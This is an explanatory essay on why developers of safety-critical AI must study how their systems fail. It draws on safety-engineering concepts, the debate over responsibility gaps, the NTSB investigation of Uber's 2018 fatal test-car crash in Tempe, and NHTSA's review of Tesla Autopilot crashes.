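# Safety-critical deployment of AI and developers' responsibility to understand how their systems fail

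## Why developers are expected to know how their systems fail

A safety-critical system is one whose errors can injure or kill people, such as a car's automatic brake or the software that controls the doses from an insulin pump. For decades engineers have built such systems with software in which people wrote every rule. More recently companies have added machine learning, in which a training procedure adjusts the numbers inside a program until its outputs fit examples that engineers have collected. The resulting program can do things that nobody managed to program by hand, such as picking out a pedestrian in a camera image, but it has no set of rules that its makers could read to predict what it will do with the next image. Many safety engineers therefore hold that whoever deploys an AI system where its errors can hurt people must first find out how it can fail, and must keep doing so while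 the system is in use.

### Basic terms

A failure mode is a distinct way a system can behave wrongly, together with the conditions that cause it. One example is a sign detector missing stop signs in heavy snow. A hazard is a state of the system that can lead to harm in some circumstances. *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) gives the example of an aircraft whose nose drops without a command. This is a hazard rather than an accident because the crew may recover if the aircraft is high enough.

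A functional insufficiency is unsafe behaviour that occurs because a design is inadequate for the situation, even though no part is broken, as when a working camera fails to detect a pedestrian against a low sun. The term comes from ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), an international standard that leaves broken parts to a separate standard and covers other hazards, including those from reasonably foreseeable misuse. Distribution shift is a difference between a model's training data and the data it receives in use. *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025), a study from the National Academies, the main scientific advisory body in the United States, gives the example of a medical-imaging system trained on patients at a university hospital and then used at a hospital for military veterans.

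### Where conventional safety engineering stops working

Conventional safety engineering starts by listing every way each part of a system can fail. In a hydraulic brake, for example, a hose can leak, a valve can stick open or shut, and a pressure sensor can read too high. For each failure, engineers note what it would do to the car, how likely it is, and what would guard against it, such as a second hydraulic circuit. They turn these notes into safety requirements, build the brake to meet them, and test whether it does. This process depends on each part having a written specification that makes clear what counts as a failure.

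The method has a very good record. According to Bloomfield and Rushby, who have worked on critical software for decades, no modern aircraft accident has resulted from a failure to check the software against its safety requirements. They trace the software-related accidents to the requirements themselves. In the fatal crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX, an automatic system pushed the nose down because of readings from a single faulty sensor, and the designers had not dealt with that fault or its consequences. The problem of unforeseen danger therefore predates machine learning, and even when engineers can inspect every part of a system, the hard step is thinking of what could go wrong.

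Developers of a learned component have no complete specification for it. Nobody can write down, in terms of pixels, what makes an image contain a car, so engineers use examples in place of a specification. As the National Academies point out, such a specification is always incomplete, since nobody can collect an example of every combination of inputs. Between the examples, safety depends on an assumption of smoothness, which is that an input between two training examples should get a response between the two. Training does not guarantee this. One classifier that told bears from dogs relied on snow in the background as evidence for bears. No part of it was broken, so developers could not have found this problem by listing broken parts.

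Roads and hospitals are also open worlds, where new things such as a new kind of vehicle or a new disease appear even within the conditions engineers designed the system for. Engineers can add a detector meant to flag anything unfamiliar. But a network learns only the features its training task requires, so the detector will miss differences between new and familiar objects in any respect that never varied in the training data.

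Autonomous systems can be safe. *The Safety of Autonomy* (McDermid, Calinescu and colleagues, 2024) cites London's Docklands Light Railway, which is autonomous and has a good safety record. Physical barriers keep people off the tracks and a signalling system controls the traffic, so engineers can predict almost everything a train will encounter. By contrast, people only ever partly specify a car's goal when they tell it to "drive from York to London", and human drivers fill in the rest. The paper concludes that engineers should keep the established methods and supplement them.

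### The argument in steps

Set out as premises, the case for the duty runs as follows.

1. Some wrong behaviours of the system can injure or kill people.
2. The people at risk, such as pedestrians and patients, cannot examine the system, and many of them never agreed to the risk.
3. The developer chooses the design, the training data and the conditions of use, and can test the system and read its records as no outsider can.
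4. Safeguards work only against failure modes that somebody has identified.
5. Whoever exposes others to a serious risk must take reasonable steps to find and reduce it.
6. So the developer must search for failure modes before deployment, with an effort that matches the possible harm, and must act on what the search turns up.
7. New situations, new users and software updates bring new failure modes after deployment.
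8. So the duty lasts as long as the system is in use.

The principle about exposing others to risk is ordinary morality and is not specific to AI. The factual premises are easier to challenge, and two of them are too strong as stated.

A foundation model is a large general-purpose model that other companies build into their own products. Bloomfield and Rushby observe that its maker typically does not know where it will be used. Whoever builds the application must then analyze the hazards. The maker is still responsible for explaining the model's general weaknesses, while the company that puts it in front of patients or drivers is responsible for understanding how it could fail in that setting.

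Some safeguards also work against failures that nobody has identified. Engineers of nuclear plants set limits on pressure, temperature and flow, and a protection system enforces them regardless of what went wrong inside the core. A low speed limit for a robotaxi works similarly. But someone still has to work out where to set the limits, so these safeguards reduce the need to search for possible failures without eliminating it.

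Professional ethics already includes a version of this expectation. Under the Association for Computing Machinery's code of ethics (ACM, 2018), a machine-learning system whose future risks nobody can reliably predict must be reassessed frequently in use "or it should not be deployed", and members must report anything that might result in major risk. Smith (2026) also treats the duty as ongoing in *Written Testimony of Professor Bryant Walker Smith*, prepared for a US Senate hearing on automated driving. He describes safety as "a marriage, not a wedding", and argues that no one-time test or approval can settle it.

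### Cummings's five conclusions

The best-known argument that developers should know how their systems fail comes from Missy Cummings, a former US Navy fighter pilot who specializes in how people work with automated machines. In late 2021 she agreed to become senior safety adviser at NHTSA, the US road-vehicle safety regulator. In *What Self-Driving Cars Tell Us About AI Risks* (IEEE Spectrum, 2023), she drew five conclusions from her time at the agency.

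Cummings first concludes that human errors in coding replace human errors in driving. Companies often cited an NHTSA figure that drivers cause 94 percent of crashes, though the agency had warned that the driver's error was only the last event in a chain and should not be read as the cause. Cummings argues that removing the driver moves human error to the start of the chain, into development, where it can lie hidden for a long time. "Coding" is a loose word for this, since many of the errors are in the training data or in an assumption about the world. This argument is the strongest support in her article for placing the duty on developers.

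She then argues that AI failure modes are hard to predict. Her example is phantom braking, when a car brakes hard for no obvious reason and may be hit from behind. By May 2022 NHTSA had received 758 complaints about it in two Tesla models. Her third conclusion is that probability estimates cannot replace judgement under uncertainty. In June 2022 a Cruise robotaxi began a left turn, wrongly predicted that an oncoming Prius would also turn, and stopped in the middle of the intersection. The Prius hit it, injuring people in both cars.

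The fourth conclusion is that maintaining AI matters as much as creating it. In March 2023 another Cruise car ran into the back of an articulated bus. By Cruise's account, the software had used the dimensions of an ordinary bus to estimate where the rear would be, and had rejected measurements from the car's lidar, a laser rangefinder, which had detected the bus correctly. The last conclusion is that AI also affects the wider system around it. A car that stops when it cannot resolve its uncertainty may protect its passengers but block a fire engine, and a driver once got stuck among 20 Cruise cars that had all lost connection to the company's operations centre.

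Some of the empirical claims that accompany these conclusions date from 2023 and are no longer current. Cummings wrote that self-driving cars had roughly twice the rate of rear-end collisions of human drivers. In February 2026, the robotaxi company Waymo told the Senate that its cars had a tenth as many crashes with serious injuries as human drivers over the same mileage (Shepardson, 2026, *Waymo to defend self-driving safety record, warn on China*, Reuters). The two figures measure different things, and the later one comes from the company itself, but the 2023 rate no longer describes automated cars in general. Cummings's claim that language models cannot assess whether their own estimates are good enough is also too strong for the models of late 2026, which differ widely in how often they decline to answer instead of guessing. Chatbots that search the web can use new information before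 it enters any model's training data.

The conclusion about wider systems has held up better. In Physics Today's *Q&A* (2026), Cummings describes a power outage in San Francisco in December 2025, when Waymo's cars stopped to wait for their remote operators and gridlocked the city. She also reports a couple of hundred test-track runs at 40 miles per hour towards an inflatable dummy, which one driver-assistance system now on sale could not reliably detect.

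### What it means to understand a failure

Understanding a failure can mean knowing when it happens, why it happens, or how often it happens. A developer can know any one of these without the others, but people who argue about the duty to understand failures often switch between them.

Knowing when a system fails means knowing the conditions, for example that the detector misses pedestrians at night, in rain, and beyond 60 metres. This is enough to restrict its use, even if the mechanism is unknown. Knowing why it fails means knowing the mechanism, as Cruise did once it had traced the bus collision to an assumption about length. With phantom braking, NHTSA had hundreds of complaints, but Cummings could still call the cause a mystery. Knowing the mechanism helps developers predict failures they have not yet seen. A developer who knows that the bear classifier relies on snow can anticipate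 an error on a dog in the snow, which the classifier's accuracy on test photographs would not reveal.

How often a system fails depends on the mix of conditions it meets. If condition *c* makes up a share *p*(*c*) of all encounters and the error rate under it is *e*(*c*), then the overall rate is the sum of *p*(*c*) × *e*(*c*) over all conditions. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a detector misses 1 percent of pedestrians by day and 20 percent at night. In a city where 5 percent of encounters happen at night, it misses 0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × 20, or about 2 percent. In a city where 30 percent happen at night, the same detector misses almost 7 percent. This is the simplest form of distribution shift, and it is why a single error rate measured in one city or hospital is a poor guide to the rate in another.

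Developers are expected to know the conditions under which their system fails, because otherwise they cannot limit its use. They are also expected to know how often it fails wherever someone has to decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable. Some developers hold that a low enough crash rate makes it unnecessary to know the conditions or mechanisms of failure, but that depends on how much mileage it takes to establish such a rate. Developers cannot yet be expected to explain the mechanisms fully, because nobody can do so for large networks. They can be expected to explain particular failures after they occur, well enough to find related ones.

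### Which kind of responsibility

Like "understand", "responsible" can mean several things. In *What’s my role?*, Ryan, Porter and colleagues (2023) distinguish four senses, building on a taxonomy by the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart. Causal responsibility means being a cause of the outcome. Role responsibility is the set of tasks and duties that come with a position, such as maintaining patient records in some hospital jobs. Legal responsibility is liability to pay compensation, obey an order or face punishment. Moral responsibility concerns whether someone deserves blame or praise.

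The argument rests mainly on role responsibility, a forward-looking duty that comes with being the developer. Here, the duty is to understand how the system fails. A company that releases an untested system and gets lucky has caused no harm and may face no legal claim, but it has still failed in that duty. Any duties the law adds are a separate question.

The role carries some moral responsibility, though blame may be the wrong model for it. *Evidencing responsibility for use of AI in safety critical systems*, a later paper by Ryan, Porter and colleagues, bases this responsibility on answerability, meaning that an agent is responsible for something if others may properly ask that agent to justify it. Whether blame follows depends on the reasons given. This suits safety engineering, where some residual risk always remains after all safeguards are in place, and where people report mistakes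 more freely if reporting them does not automatically bring punishment.

If developers had no duty to look for failures, the ordinary conditions for moral responsibility would reward ignorance. *Don't blame me* (2026), a study of people who oversee automated systems, notes that responsibility usually requires both a causal link to the outcome and sufficient understanding of the situation. In its experiment, participants who had no meaningful choice before a drone crash felt that they knew less and saw a weaker link between themselves and the crash. Limited understanding may be a fair excuse for an overseer, but if it also excused developers, a company could reduce its blame by not investigating how its system fails. Blame would then tend to fall on the nearest human operator, who becomes what some researchers call a "liability sink", bearing the consequences of outputs that the operator neither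 produced nor had the means to understand.

### The objection that nobody can foresee every failure

Developers can't have a duty to list every way a neural network, the kind of model behind most current machine learning, could fail, because doing so is impossible. *Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows* (Hilbert, 2026) puts the number of possible full-length prompts to the language model GPT-4 at about 10^640,000. The larger problem is that nobody knows which inputs a network will get wrong, and this would be true even of a vision network that always gave the same output for the same image. Cummings now attributes part of the difficulty to randomness, since a chatbot can answer the same question differently twice, but this is a smaller problem.

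The philosophical version of the objection predates the systems at issue. Matthias argued in *The responsibility gap* (2004) that the maker or operator of a learning machine is in principle unable to predict its behaviour, and so cannot be morally responsible or liable for it. On this view, society must either stop using such machines, which Matthias thought unrealistic, or accept a gap in which nobody answers for the harm they cause. *The Accountability Horizon* (2026) sorts the later debate into three positions. Fatalists think nothing can close the gap, deflationists think existing institutions can absorb the remaining uncertainty, and others propose new forms of responsibility to fill the gap, such as vicarious responsibility.

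Defenders of the duty reply that it requires developers to search for failures, limit use to conditions that the search has covered, monitor for failures it missed, and disclose what they know. It does not require them to foresee everything. Hilbert explains the reasoning with a fair die, whose manufacturer cannot know the next throw but did choose the number of faces. If throwing the same number five times in a row would cause damage, the manufacturer can work out the odds (1 in 1,296 for any five throws) and must warn people or change the design. Similarly, liability for an AI system requires that a *category* of harm was foreseeable, judged by what the party "knew or should have known". *Operational Agency* (2026) adds that a developer cannot plead ignorance of risks identified in its own system's logs.

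Hilbert bases this on the further claim that an unbroken chain of human intentions runs from the system's objective to every output. That claim seems to add little support, because an engineer can intend every design choice and still have no way to anticipate a kind of harm. The reply depends on foreseeability, so it is only as strong as developers' ability to foresee categories of harm.

It largely succeeds against Matthias. A maker who cannot predict a machine's behaviour can still predict that it will sometimes surprise everyone, and decides with that knowledge whether to run it at full speed on a crowded street. Matthias's choice between giving up the machines and accepting the responsibility gap also omits the option engineers use most, deploying the machine more narrowly. Developers can also have a duty to search for failures even if they will not find them all. ACM's code acknowledges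 "the improbability of anticipating every possible operating condition" and still asks professionals to take responsibility.

However, the measures in this reply provide less safety than they may appear to. The National Academies find that the validity of a learned component rests on assumptions that nobody can check before deployment, chiefly that the unfamiliar objects used in testing resemble those the system will meet in use. Developers therefore cannot measure what even a thorough search has missed. Limiting a car to conditions it can handle requires the car to recognise when it has left them, and it may rely on the same error-prone vision that caused the concern. Monitoring detects a failure only after it has happened to somebody. Disclosure helps a hospital choose a product but does not protect pedestrians.

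Whether a failure is foreseeable also depends on how broadly it is described. Anyone can foresee that a car may hit someone, but this is too general to help an engineer. It is more useful to predict that the car will misjudge the rear of an articulated bus, but this is far harder to think of in advance. The duty has to apply at a level between the two where a safeguard is possible, such as vehicles of unusual length or shape. Incidents help to fix that level. In Smith's words, "One unforeseen risk points to many more foreseeable risks", and a company whose car has hit an articulated bus has little excuse for failing to anticipate a similar problem with a long trailer. A developer's duty therefore grows as experience makes more failures foreseeable.

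No one has settled how much searching for failures is enough. Ryan and colleagues count more than 400 AI standards but find no established consensus on good engineering practice for safety-critical uses. A developer that stops early can therefore claim it was diligent, and an injured person will struggle to prove otherwise. If a developer has searched well and someone is still hurt, blaming the developer may be unfair, so part of Matthias's responsibility gap remains. Even then, the developer has to explain what it looked for and why it stopped.

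An honest search for failures should lead developers to reject some uses of AI. The National Academies judge that current machine-learned components fall short of safety-critical standards, because their training gives little weight to rare events and cannot guarantee consistent performance across all operating conditions. A developer who accepts that judgement can add a simpler safeguard that engineers can check, confine the component to places where its errors do little damage, or leave it out.

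## Uber's test car in Tempe, 2018

On the evening of 18 March 2018, one of Uber's self-driving test cars hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, a 49-year-old woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Her death was the first involving an automated test vehicle. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a US agency that investigates accidents and can recommend changes but not order them, obtained the car's log of what its software had detected and planned. Investigators also collected Uber's records and interviewed its staff, so readers can compare what went wrong with what the company knew beforehand.

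According to the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), Uber's Advanced Technologies Group had fitted a Volvo XC90 with an automated driving system. Uber designed the system to do all the driving on routes the company had mapped in advance, at speeds up to 45 mph, by day or night, and in any weather except heavy rain or snow. An Uber employee, Rafaela Vasquez, sat in the driver's seat to watch the road and take over if necessary. Uber's cars had already driven the route about 50,000 times.

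### The last six seconds

The car's radar first detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact, when she was about 350 feet ahead. The software tracked her until the crash, but it kept changing how it classified her and where it predicted she would go.

| Seconds before impact | Speed (mph) | Label | Predicted movement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44.3 | vehicle | none |
| 5.2 | 44.6 | other (unknown object) | stationary |
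| 4.2 | 44.8 | vehicle | stationary |
| 3.9 | 44.8 | vehicle | along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | 44.7 | alternates between vehicle and other | alternates between stationary and along the left lane |
| 2.6 | 44.6 | bicycle | stationary |
| 2.5 | 44.6 | bicycle | along the left lane |
| 1.5 | 43.8 | other | stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | 43.2 | bicycle | fully in the car's path |
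| 0.2 | 40.5 | bicycle | fully in the car's path |

At 1.5 seconds before impact, the software planned to steer around Herzberg to the right. By 1.2 seconds that was no longer possible, and the software registered an emergency, but for the next second it did not brake in response. It then sounded an alert and began to plan a gentle slowdown. Vasquez took the wheel 0.02 seconds before the car hit Herzberg at 39 mph, and braked 0.7 seconds after the impact. The car had slowed slightly before the impact, mainly because it was approaching a planned right turn.

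The log contains no sensor or system fault. This was a functional insufficiency because the software did what Uber designed it to do, but the design was inadequate for a woman walking a bicycle across a road.

### Why the software did not predict that she would cross

The software predicted an object's movement from its earlier positions and from the usual goal of objects with its label. A vehicle in a lane, for example, usually continues along it. But whenever the label changed, the software discarded the earlier positions and treated the object as new, according to NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*. A single position gives no speed or direction, so after almost every change of label the software predicted that Herzberg would stay where she was. When a label lasted a little longer, the software predicted that she would travel along the left lane, as a car or a bicycle would. The software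 assigned no goal to an object labelled "other" and counted it as a possible obstacle only if it was already directly in the car's path.

Uber's software also assigned no goal to pedestrians who were away from a crosswalk. It could still predict that such a person would cross by extrapolating from their speed, but only if it labelled them a pedestrian continuously. It never labelled Herzberg a pedestrian, which NTSB attributes to a design that made no allowance for people crossing between junctions. The two weaknesses made each other worse, because the software needed a record of past movement to predict the path of a pedestrian without a goal, but it discarded that record whenever the label changed. The objects that were hardest to classify therefore lost their records.

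Uber knew that people crossed roads outside crosswalks. Its training course for operators included motorized dummies that simulated jaywalkers, and operators told the NTSB that they routinely met real ones while the cars were driving themselves. The wide median beside the crash site had a brick pattern that looked like a footpath, although signs told pedestrians to use the crosswalk. The danger was foreseeable and specific enough to design for, but Uber left it out of the software despite preparing its operators for it.

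It is less clear that Uber knew what discarding the tracking history could do. The NTSB lists 37 earlier crashes and incidents involving Uber's cars in autonomous mode, and none of the cars hit a pedestrian. But the company regularly reviewed video from its cars and had thousands of trips to draw on. It could probably have found cases in which the label changed while a person was in the road, and checked what the software predicted next.

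### Emergency braking and false alarms

The software treated a situation as an emergency if avoiding a collision would require braking harder than 7 m/s² (about 0.7 g) or increasing the braking faster than 5 m/s³. When it detected an emergency, it began what Uber called action suppression. It withheld braking for one second while it checked that the hazard was real and looked for another path, unless the operator took over sooner. It did not alert the operator when this second began.

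If the hazard was still there after the second had passed, the car braked as hard as the two limits allowed, provided that this could still prevent a collision. Otherwise, it sounded an alert and slowed gradually, because Uber had ruled out full braking that would only make a crash less severe.

Uber told NTSB that it had introduced action suppression because of false alarms, in which the software detected a nonexistent hazard and might have made the car swerve or brake violently. The concern was reasonable, since needless braking can cause rear-end collisions. Other vehicles had rear-ended Uber's test cars in 25 of the 37 earlier incidents, though NTSB does not say whether needless braking caused any of them.

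Uber had found one way its system could fail and added a safeguard against it, but the safeguard made a different failure more dangerous because the car would now delay its response even when the hazard was real. The NTSB accepted that briefly withholding an action can be reasonable in a system under development, where engineers expect errors. It objected to combining the delay with the rule against braking to soften a crash, which left the operator as the main protection in an emergency.

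Uber also disabled the Volvo's own forward collision warning and automatic emergency braking whenever Uber's system was driving. Both features could detect pedestrians. Uber and Volvo said they were disabled because the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and could interfere with each other, and because the brakes had no way to prioritize one system's commands if both sent them.

Volvo later simulated how its own system would have responded, using 20 variations of Herzberg's walking speed and angle. The simulated car avoided her in 17 and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. These results may be optimistic, because the simulation assumed ideal sensors and Volvo rated the pedestrian function only up to 43 mph, about the speed of Uber's car at the time. But Thatcham Research, a British vehicle-testing organisation, staged the crash on a closed course with a dummy pushing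 a bicycle, and a standard XC90 either avoided the dummy or slowed considerably before hitting it.

### How much braking could have helped

The NTSB did not publish an estimate of what Uber's system could have achieved by braking immediately within its own limits. The following calculation uses the agency's figures, but the agency did not make it.

When the software registered the emergency, the car was moving at 43.2 mph, or 19.3 metres per second. From the logged speeds, it was about 22.3 metres from the point of impact. A car that starts at speed *v*₀ and brakes at a constant rate *a* over a distance *d* ends at a speed *v* given by

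*v*² = *v*₀² − 2*ad*

With *a* at the system's limit of 7 m/s², *v*² is 19.3² − 2 × 7 × 22.3, or about 60. The car would have hit Herzberg at 7.8 m/s, roughly 17 mph instead of 39. It would also have reached her about 0.4 seconds later, which might have given her time to get most of the way out of its path.

This assumes that the brakes reach full force instantly. Uber limited how quickly braking could increase to 5 m/s³, so it would have taken 1.4 seconds to reach 7 m/s², and the car had only 1.2 seconds left. It would still have hit her at more than 30 mph. Removing the one-second delay would therefore have achieved little unless Uber had also let the car brake to make a crash less severe and let braking build up faster.

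Earlier braking would have made far more difference. The car first detected Herzberg when she was 107 metres away. At the speed it was then going, it needed about 28 metres to stop at 7 m/s², or about 41 metres with the gradual build-up. A car shouldn't brake for every object it detects in a turning lane at that distance, but this one could have waited until a little over two seconds before the impact and still stopped within both limits. At that point the software still predicted that a bicycle would continue along the neighbouring lane. Bad prediction therefore caused most of the delay, and the braking rules then prevented most of what the car could still have done.

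### A single operator as the safeguard

The software gave no warning when it began to withhold braking, so Vasquez had to notice the danger herself. The NTSB calculated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to see Herzberg and start responding in time to prevent the crash. An operator who looked up only when the emergency began would have been too late, so the one-second delay could help only an operator who was already reacting.

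Vasquez was not watching the road, though accounts differ on what she was looking at. Video from inside the car showed her looking down towards the bottom of the centre console for 34 percent of the time the car was moving, and 23 times in the last three minutes. Her personal phone was streaming a television programme throughout the trip, and the NTSB concluded that she was looking at that phone. Her lawyers later said that the programme was playing on a phone on the passenger seat and that she was looking at a messaging program for Uber staff on a work phone, according to NHPR's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment* (2023).

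Until the autumn of 2017, each test car carried two employees. One watched the road while the other, in the passenger seat, used a laptop to note anything unusual the car did. Uber then installed a tablet that made the notes easier to enter, and gave both jobs to the driver. It told the NTSB that this allowed it to put more test cars on the road. The change removed a colleague who might have noticed a hazard and whose presence would have discouraged the driver from using a phone. It also gave the driver a reason to look away from the road.

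Between April 2017 and February 2018, Uber used video to catch 18 operators breaking its rule against phones. It dismissed nine and retrained the others. But it checked the video infrequently, usually after somebody had reported a problem, and the NTSB found no sign that anyone had reviewed Vasquez's recordings before the crash. She had completed the route 73 times with the car driving itself, and long experience without trouble can lead people to stop monitoring a machine closely.

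The weakness of this safeguard was therefore easier to discover than that of the software. Uber already had the camera and had disciplined staff for looking at their phones, so it could learn without analyzing a neural network that a lone operator might do the same.

### What NTSB concluded about Uber

The NTSB concluded that the probable cause of the crash was Vasquez's failure to monitor the road and the automated system. It listed Uber's inadequate risk assessment, ineffective oversight of operators and lack of measures against their growing inattention as contributing factors. It attributed all three to an inadequate safety culture, the shared values, habits and skills that determine how an organisation manages risk. The other contributing factors were Herzberg's decision to cross away from a crosswalk, possibly because methamphetamine had impaired her judgement, and Arizona's weak oversight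 of testing.

NTSB based its finding on safety culture on specific gaps. Uber's self-driving division employed more than 1,000 people but had no safety department, no formal safety plan, and no manager whose only job was to assess the risk of testing on public roads. The head of operations did this as an extra duty and had no experience in safety management. Uber applied its drug-testing policy only sporadically and did not test Vasquez even after the crash. Neither drugs nor fatigue on her part played a role in the crash, but NTSB took the neglected policy as evidence of how the company treated its own rules.

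Bruce Landsberg, NTSB's vice chairman, went further in a separate statement. He called the crash "predictable and avoidable" and described Uber as complacent because it had removed the second employee when testing seemed to be going well. The evidence supports his view that an inattentive operator and people crossing midblock were predictable, but it does not establish that Uber foresaw how the changing labels, the missing goal and the delayed braking would combine. Even so, Uber could have run a structured search for hazards, starting from the known parts and asking what would happen if the software misjudged a pedestrian while the operator was looking down. Uber had no employee whose only job was to ask such questions.

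### What Uber changed

Uber stopped testing on public roads the day after the crash, and Arizona's governor suspended the company's permission to test a week later. Uber resumed testing in December 2018 on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh, at no more than 25 mph and with two employees in each car. A new camera system sounded a chime when the person in the driver's seat looked away for several seconds, and sent a report to a supervisor.

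The revised software kept an object's earlier positions when its label changed, and could predict that a pedestrian intended to cross the road at any point. Uber gradually removed action suppression, allowed emergency braking even when it could only make a crash less severe, and raised the limit on how quickly braking could increase, from 5 to 20 m/s³. By the same rough arithmetic as before, the higher limit would have cut the impact speed to the low 20s mph even if the car had started braking only 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber also moved its radars to a different frequency and worked with Volvo to set priorities between their two braking systems, so that Volvo's could stay on. Uber had switched off Volvo's system because of technical problems that were solved within nine months.

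Uber ran the sensor data from the crash through software from September 2018. The NTSB reports that this version labelled Herzberg a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original impact, predicted that she would cross, and began braking more than four seconds before impact. Uber ran the simulation itself, on a crash its engineers had already studied, so the result is weak evidence of how the software would handle an unfamiliar case. It does show that the car's existing sensors had collected enough information to avoid the crash.

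According to Uber, removing action suppression also did not increase false alarms. But that was at 25 mph, after the company had changed much else, so it doesn't settle whether Uber could have done without the delay at 45 mph in early 2018. A lower speed limit would have avoided the dilemma, since it reduces the harm from both needless and late braking.

According to the NTSB, Uber had already planned changes to various technical and operational areas before Herzberg died. The agency does not specify which, but if they included any of the changes described above, Uber was testing at 45 mph with weaknesses it had already decided to correct.

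### The recommendations

The NTSB made six recommendations in November 2019. It asked NHTSA, the road-vehicle safety regulator, to require a safety self-assessment from anyone testing an automated driving system on public roads, and to evaluate whether the plans in those assessments included adequate safeguards. It asked Arizona to require developers to apply for permission to test and submit a plan for managing crashes and inattentive operators, and to have experts review the applications. Arizona had not required an application from companies that kept an operator in the car, and other developers could still test there as Uber had. The NTSB also asked the association of state motor-vehicle administrators to encourage other states to adopt the same application and review requirements, and asked Uber to finish building a formal system for managing safety.

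NHTSA already invited developers to publish self-assessments. Only 16 had done so, although 62 held permits to test in California. Ensar Becic, who led NTSB's work on the car's automation, said some of the assessments "read like marketing brochures" (The Truth About Cars, *Regulators, Mount Up*, 2019).

NHTSA (2020) declined both recommendations for the time being in a letter the following March. It argued that developers had not agreed on how to evaluate such information from a safety perspective, and that voluntary disclosure was the best and quickest way to improve transparency and safety. The lack of agreed measures was a real problem, and NTSB had acknowledged how hard it would be to devise one for a car's perception. But that lack is a better reason for not grading the reports than for not requiring them. Even without an agreed measure of perception, a regulator can ask whether a company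 has a safety manager or checks its operators' video. In its *2021 Comments to NHTSA Framework for ADS Safety ANPRM* (2021), NTSB again asked for a requirement that safety-critical information about systems under development be available and evaluated.

### The operator and the company in law

Prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide in September 2020. In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment, and the judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation. The prosecutor told the court that Vasquez had "one job and one job only", to watch the road. Her lawyer argued that Uber should share the blame for leaving her alone in the car, and that a crash was "not a question of if but when", NHPR reported. *Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels*, an article in the Arizona State Law Journal, questions whether it is reasonable to expect anyone to respond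 instantly in such a situation.

Vasquez only partly fits the idea of a liability sink, the nearest human who bears the consequences of a system's failure. She had been trained, she knew the rule about phones, and according to the NTSB she could probably have prevented the crash by watching the road. But Uber chose the braking rules and decided that one person was enough, and it faced no criminal charge. An Arizona county attorney concluded in March 2019 that there was no basis for holding the company criminally liable.

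Uber settled with members of Herzberg's family within two weeks of her death. A settlement does not decide whether a design was negligent. Even if a claim for damages had gone to trial, the jury could not have seen the NTSB's account of Uber's choices, because federal law bars the agency's accident reports from evidence in such cases.

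## Tesla Autopilot and the driver as backup

Companies that sell driver-assistance systems rely on their customers to catch the systems' mistakes, a job Uber trained and paid someone to do in its test car. Tesla's Autopilot is a driver-assistance system that combines Traffic-Aware Cruise Control, which holds a set speed and brakes to keep its distance from the car in front, with Autosteer, which keeps the car in its lane. It is a Level 2 system on the Society of Automotive Engineers' scale, so the driver must watch the road at all times and respond to hazards as if the system were off.

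Using the driver as backup lets a carmaker sell software that misses some hazards, because the driver is expected to notice them. The safety of this arrangement depends on how often the driver and the software miss the same hazard.

### Why attention fades as the system improves

Automation complacency is the tendency to stop checking a machine closely because it usually works. Robert Sumwalt, a former chair of the NTSB, has acknowledged that highly automated systems can cause it "due to the perception of high reliability". Having to correct the car every few minutes reminds a driver to watch the road. After weeks without a correction, watching seems pointless to the driver and a phone becomes more tempting.

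A better system can therefore lead to more crashes. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an early version meets 100 situations it cannot handle in every 10,000 miles, and that drivers miss one in 1,000 of them. That gives 0.1 crashes per 10,000 miles. Engineers then improve the software until it meets only one such situation in the same distance, but drivers have relaxed and now miss one in five. Crashes double to 0.2 per 10,000 miles. If drivers had missed only one in 100, crashes would have fallen by 90 percent. A developer that tests the software without studying its drivers cannot tell whether an improvement will lead to more crashes or fewer.

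Driver monitoring is meant to limit inattention. For years Tesla relied on a sensor that measured the turning force of the driver's hands on the wheel. Hands on the wheel are only a rough sign that the driver is watching the road, and owners shared ways to fool the sensor, such as wedging an orange or a water bottle into the wheel, according to Marquette University Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects*. A driver who ignored repeated warnings got a "strikeout", which disabled Autopilot only until the driver shifted into park and back into drive.

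### What NHTSA found in the crashes

NHTSA began investigating Autopilot after Teslas using it hit emergency vehicles at the roadside. In June 2022 it upgraded the case to an engineering analysis, EA22-002, which it closed in April 2024. Investigators reviewed 956 crashes reported up to August 2023. According to NHTSA's *Autopilot System Driver Controls* (2024), they excluded 489 because the data were inadequate, another vehicle was at fault, Autopilot was off or the crash was otherwise unrelated. In 211 of the remaining 467, the front of the Tesla hit a vehicle, person or object in its path. Thirteen of those crashes were fatal, killing 14 people.

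For 109 of the frontal crashes, investigators could estimate how long the hazard would have been visible to an attentive driver. NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024) gives these results:

| Time the hazard was visible before impact | Crashes | Share |
|---|---|---|
| 10 seconds or more | 19 | 17% |
| 5 to 10 seconds | 40 | 37% |
| 2 to 5 seconds | 42 | 39% |
| Less than 2 seconds | 8 | 7% |

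A car at 65 mph covers about 145 metres in five seconds. It needs about 104 metres to stop on a dry road if the driver takes 1.5 seconds to react and then brakes at 7 m/s². Yet in 82 percent of the 135 incidents in which investigators could establish the driver's response, the driver did not brake or braked less than a second before impact. In 78 percent, the driver did not steer or steered less than a second before impact.

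These figures don't measure how much Autopilot reduces attention. NHTSA studied crashes, so the sample leaves out every Autopilot user who looked up in time. It also has no comparison group of people driving similar cars without Autopilot, and those drivers also crash because they are looking at their phones. A study of complacency would need to follow the same people with and without the system, or track their behaviour over months of use.

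Even without a comparison group, the crashes show that Tesla's driver-monitoring system was failing as a safeguard. Drivers crashed while meeting its requirements, so a driver could meet them without paying attention.

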